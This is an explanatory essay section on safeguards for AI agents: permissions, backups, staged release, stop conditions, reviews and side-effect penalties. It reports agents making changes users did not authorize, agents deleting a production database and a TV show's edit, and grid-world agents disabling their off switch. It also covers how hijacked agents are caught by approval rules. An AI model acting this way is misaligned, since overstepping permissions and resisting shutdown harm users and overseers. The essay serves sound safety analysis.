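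Agents often change more than they were asked to. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agents made a change the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. A company that checked only whether the agent finished the task would have counted that 12.8% as successes. Unauthorized changes were more common when an item belonged to a larger structure, such as a series of meetings (22.1%), than when it stood alone (9.4%). The test counted unauthorized changes whether or not they did any harm, and newer models may make fewer of them.

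Narrow permissions would prevent only some of these changes. In one type of task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent makes a mistake if it also comments on a linked internal ticket. An agent with access only to email could not make that mistake. In another type, the user asks the agent to forward an email, but two emails match the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, but permission to forward email would let it send either one. Across all the ambiguous tasks, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time.

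An AI agent with broad access can do serious damage by mistake. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an upcoming season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that its mistake erased months of work. If the reports are right, there was no adequate limit on what the agent could change, and probably no usable backup either, since the show could not air.

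An agent's permissions can also narrow during a task. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) used recordings of 2,158 earlier runs to test a rule under which an agent that has read any data needs approval before sending anything to a destination outside an approved list. In 29 of these runs, an attacker had hijacked the agent and the researchers could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule requiring approval before any change would have covered 18. The other 11 were covered only because the rule treated visiting a web page as a way to leak data. In harmless runs, the rule would have required about 1.6 approvals each, almost the same as the simpler rule.

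Permissions that are too narrow can make an agent's forecasts worse. The storage agent can't find out that the yearly report uses a folder unless it can read the reporting team's program. So where privacy allows, the company should set tighter limits on what the agent can change than on what it can read.

### Backups and undo

Being able to undo an action can turn a large loss into a small one, even if nobody knows what the loss will be. In the earlier example, deleting a folder saved $1,200 a year in storage but carried an expected loss of $1,500. Suppose the company keeps a copy for 400 days on storage that costs a tenth as much, or about $130 in total. If someone can restore the folder in an afternoon, at a cost of $400, and the report still meets its deadline, the expected loss falls to $12. Deleting the folder is then worthwhile, even though the forecast is no better than before.

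Waghmare and Sufi consider a change fully reversible only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the third condition as soon as the customer reads it.

By that standard, agents can already do many things that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that connect agents to services such as databases, code repositories and payment systems. Of the 203 tools that did more than read data, they put 115 (57%) in the least reversible of their five classes. The labels are drafts written with AI help. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, only 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a less reversible class. The 57% is therefore rough, and it describes the tools available rather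 than how often agents use them.

Undoing a change can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of another person, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This reversed the agent's change but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved both when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when the edits overlapped, the program left the conflict unresolved. The longer the storage company waits before restoring a folder, the more likely it is that someone has built something new in its place.

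Backups can also be incomplete or out of date. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("Database destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026 after mistaking it for a test database. Backups recovered only part of the data. Antipov treats the case as a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can do. A separate login that worked only on the test database would have prevented the loss. A better forecast of what the command would do might not have helped, because the agent was wrong about which database it was using.

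A company should therefore practice restoring its backups, and keep them where the agent cannot delete them. Some newer systems also restore the agent itself. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's working context and its environment to an earlier checkpoint, but keeps a record of the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. It could not take back a message that someone outside the system had already read.

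### Staged release

Changes to software or settings triggered about two-thirds of the outages in Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of reports that its engineers wrote after incidents between 2010 and 2017. New software versions triggered 37% of the outages and new configurations 31%. These figures do not show how often a change causes an outage, since Google also makes a very large number of changes that cause no trouble.

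In a staged release, engineers first apply a change to a small group, called a canary, and compare that group with everyone else. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If that version handles only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail, and engineers can withdraw it before it reaches everyone else.

How much a first stage can reveal depends on its size. Suppose a company with a million users applies a change to 10,000 of them, chosen at random.

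| How often the change harms a user | Expected cases among 10,000 | Chance of at least one case | Expected cases among 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | About 10% | 10 |
| Only when nearly everyone has the change | 0 | 0% | Possibly everyone |

If each user has a chance p of being harmed, the chance of at least one case among n users is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000, the chance of at least one case among 10,000 users is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. The company would have to include about 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

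Even ten cases may be hard to recognize. Ten crashes of a type that nobody has seen before are easy to notice. But if 5 in 1,000 users already have a similar crash in an ordinary week, the company would expect 50 crashes among 10,000 users without the change and 60 with it. Even without the change, 60 or more would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

A harm that arises only when everyone changes their behavior won't show up in the first stage, however closely the company watches it. Suppose a navigation app starts sending drivers down a side street that can carry 500 cars an hour. Releasing the change to 1% of users adds 50 cars an hour and everyone on the street saves time, but releasing it to all users adds 5,000 and traffic stops. A rival may also ignore a price change that affects 1% of a company's customers but respond when it affects all of them. The company can reduce this risk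 by adding several larger stages, such as 10%, 25% and 50%, and pausing at each. The pauses give it a chance to notice the street filling up before traffic stops.

Slow harms are also easy to miss. Google points out that a team releasing new software every day cannot let each test run for a week, and that a test at a quiet time of day is unlikely to reveal problems that occur only under heavy load. If the storage agent cleaned up one team's folders in June and the company watched for a month, the test would not include the yearly report. A faulty change can also harm the comparison group, for example by overloading a server that both groups use. The comparison would then not reveal the problem, because both groups would look equally bad.

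Companies that use staged release report good results. The navigation company Waze estimates that staged release can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud. *Gandalf* (2020) describes a system that watches releases in Microsoft's Azure cloud and decides whether each should continue. For one group of services, its precision over 18 months was 92.4%, so about one in 13 of its alarms was false. Its recall was 100%, meaning that no bad release caused a major outage in Azure's computing service. These are the companies' own figures, and none comes from comparing similar changes released with and without stages.

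A rollback, which reverses a release, works only if a recent change caused the problem. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved 15.2% of incidents this way. The others needed a different remedy, such as a new setting or a higher limit.

### Monitoring with stop conditions

A stop condition specifies what to measure, what result is unacceptable, and what will happen if that result occurs. People should agree on it before the agent starts, because by the time a bad result appears, they may have a deadline to meet and a reason to explain the result away.

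Meta, which owns Facebook, checks every change to its live software and settings this way. Its system compares machines that have received a change with similar machines that have not, so that ordinary daily swings in traffic don't set off an alarm (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*). If the changed machines do worse than the rule allows, most of Meta's release systems restore the previous version automatically, while others pause and call an engineer.

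False alarms were a major problem because engineers stopped investigating checks that often raised them. Some checks had limits that were too strict, some covered too few machines to give a stable result, and others became outdated as the services they monitored changed. Over one year, Meta reduced the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, and two senior engineers who examined 500 random failures found nearly the same rate. The lower rate alone does not show that the checks still catch real problems, because a check that never raises an alarm also has no false positives.

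The storage company faces the same trade-off when it chooses a limit. Suppose about two programs a week normally fail because a file is missing, and the agent's deletions would raise this to five.

| Stop deletions if this many programs fail in a week | False alarms with no extra harm | Chance of stopping in a given week if deletions cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | About one week in three | 88% |
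| 7 or more | About once in four years | 24% |

With the stricter limit, the company would keep halting the agent for no reason, and people would soon ignore the alarm. With the looser limit, harmful deletions would continue for about four weeks on average before the alarm. That may be acceptable if the company can restore every folder. The company could also count only failures that name a folder the agent deleted. Almost none of these would occur by chance, so even one could be enough reason to stop the agent.

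A limit chosen by testing it on old data can miss problems too rare to appear in that data. Meta lets engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past measurements, including known incidents, to see what it would have caught. Thirty days is probably enough for faults that appear within hours, but it would usually leave out a report that runs once a year.

Monitoring also misses harm that appears where nobody is looking. KL and colleagues found that the most painful failures often crossed from one service to another, where the team making the change had no checks. Meta now uses past data to identify which services depend on each other, and automatically runs the checks of the important ones too. The storage company could similarly include every team's error log in its stop condition.

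An agent can also do damage faster than anyone can respond. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes Claude Code allegedly deleting more than 450 files a second. In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). A stop condition that someone checks every hour would be useless at that speed. If the storage system itself limited deletions to 100 files an hour, an agent could delete at most 100 before the next check.

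### Review afterward

A review can prevent the next failure if it separates the event that started the harm from the weakness that allowed it. Google's engineers record both on a standard form, which lets Google look for patterns across thousands of incidents. In the case of the yearly report, the trigger was the deletion, and the underlying cause was the lack of a list of which programs read which folders. A rule against deleting that folder would address only the trigger, and the agent could still break another team's program.

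Small failures are worth reviewing too. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* draws three lessons from a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016. The storage company could learn as much from a folder that someone restored just in time as from one whose loss ruined a report. Each surprise should also go into the record that the agent uses for its base rates.

Reviews cover only harm that somebody noticed and traced to its cause. They can also have no effect, as with the planners who had decades of evidence about cost overruns and kept underestimating costs. Someone with a budget and a deadline has to make the changes a review recommends.

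### Plans that promise to "monitor and adjust"

Environmental managers combine monitoring and review in what they call adaptive management. Morrison-Saunders and Arts define it as a deliberate, repeated process in which managers monitor a project systematically, evaluate the results, and learn from them. They distinguish this from "managing adaptively", which means learning from mistakes as they happen to come up. For example, a quarry practises adaptive management if it monitors the noise at nearby houses and has already agreed to build a barrier when the noise exceeds a certain level, rather than waiting for complaints before considering what to do.

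Adaptive management does not require an accurate forecast at the start, which is useful because many environmental forecasts have been inaccurate. But it depends on monitoring, which is often weak once a project has been approved, as the missing data in the British audit showed. The developer normally pays for monitoring, and by then it already has its permit. Morrison-Saunders and Arts therefore recommend making follow-up a legal condition of approval where possible, with a dedicated team and enough money. They also describe follow-up by regulators, local residents, Indigenous peoples or independent experts. Their guidance is informed advice based on the views of a panel of specialists, not evidence that these measures work.

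Some projects can't be adjusted much, however good the monitoring is. Once a mine has exposed rock that produces acid, the operator can treat the water but can't put the rock back as it was. The water may need treatment for decades, and the company responsible may no longer exist to pay for it.

An approver should therefore give little credit to a plan that only promises to monitor and adjust. A useful plan states what will be measured, what limit will trigger action, what the action is, who is responsible and where the money will come from, so that anyone can check later whether it was followed. It also shows that the action will still be possible when the limit is reached. For the storage agent, the plan might read: "For 400 days, the storage manager will check every team's error log each morning. If any program fails because of a missing folder, the manager will stop deletions that day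 and restore the folder from the archive, which the company has paid to keep for that whole period."

### Side-effect penalties

The safeguards described so far act on the agent from outside. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers also tried to build caution into the agent's own goals. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Rewarding an agent for a task is fairly easy, but nobody can list every side effect it should avoid.

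In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty for actions that put possible future situations out of reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a broader version called attainable utility preservation. It penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the formula as:

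R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and R′ is the reward after the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of goal *i*, one of *n* other goals, the agent could achieve if it took the action and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Qᵢ(s, nothing) is the same quantity if the agent did nothing for that step. The penalty is the average difference between these two values across the *n* goals, multiplied by λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

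Suppose the storage agent has three other goals: producing reports from old data, answering an auditor's questions, and storing new files. The table shows how each action would change its ability to achieve them, with λ set to 2.

| Action | Task reward | Old reports | Auditor's questions | New files | Average change | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the folder | 10 | −8 | −1 | +3 | 4 | 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 |
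| Move it to a cheaper disk | 7 | −1 | 0 | +2 | 1 | 7 − 2 × 1 = 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes the agent move the folder instead of deleting it. If λ were 8, deletion would score −22 and moving would score −1, so the agent would do nothing.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it applies even when the agent creates space for new files. Turner and colleagues included gains because they wanted to discourage agents from gaining power. For example, an agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

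The other goals don't need to include the one people care about. Smashing a machine makes it harder to achieve any goal that uses the machine, so the damage can show up even when the goals are chosen at random. In the 2019 tests, which used tiny grid worlds, five random goals were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out.

The 2020 tests used SafeLife, a larger game in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for tasks such as creating gray cells, and side effects meant damage to green patterns that the reward ignored. With a single additional goal, which the agent learned from random exploration, the penalty cut side effects to 27.8% of the usual level on one task, but only to about three quarters on another. On a task where new cells appeared at random, it cut them to 39% while the agent earned 11% more reward. A simpler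 penalty for any change from the starting state did better on some tasks where little changed by itself, but it usually left the agent with no reward on the random task. When λ was too large, the agent stopped moving.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a blog post about the results, Turner was pleased that the method worked in a larger world but remained somewhat pessimistic about applying such penalties directly to very advanced AI. Later researchers have adapted the idea to agents built on language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the other goals with scores from several AI overseers and adjust λ after each observed violation. They acknowledge that this is less suited to very rare catastrophes. *RLVP* (2026) penalizes specific actions that a program can check during training, such as running a destructive command.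 Penalties alone can teach an agent to do nothing, so the method also rewards correct actions.

Attainable utility preservation still depends on forecasts, because every Q in the formula is a prediction. If the storage agent does not know that any report uses the old folder, it will predict that deleting the folder won't change its ability to produce reports. The average change from deletion then falls from 4 to about 1.3, and the reward after the penalty rises from 2 to about 7.3. Moving the folder scores about 5.7, so the agent deletes it.

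Delayed effects caused a similar failure in 2019. In one grid world, people would switch the agent off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. An agent that did nothing on the first step could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately seemed to change little and received only a small penalty. Turner and colleagues suggested comparing outcomes several steps ahead, but the agents they gave this ability had perfect models of their small worlds.

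Agents in an office have no perfect model, and models that look sound can be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to write formal models of nine simple games. Of the 135 results, 134 passed strict checks for internal consistency, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' version. The average match was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two people can describe the same game in more or less detail. But if a model leaves out the yearly report, a penalty based on that model will not protect the report, and the company will still need the backup.
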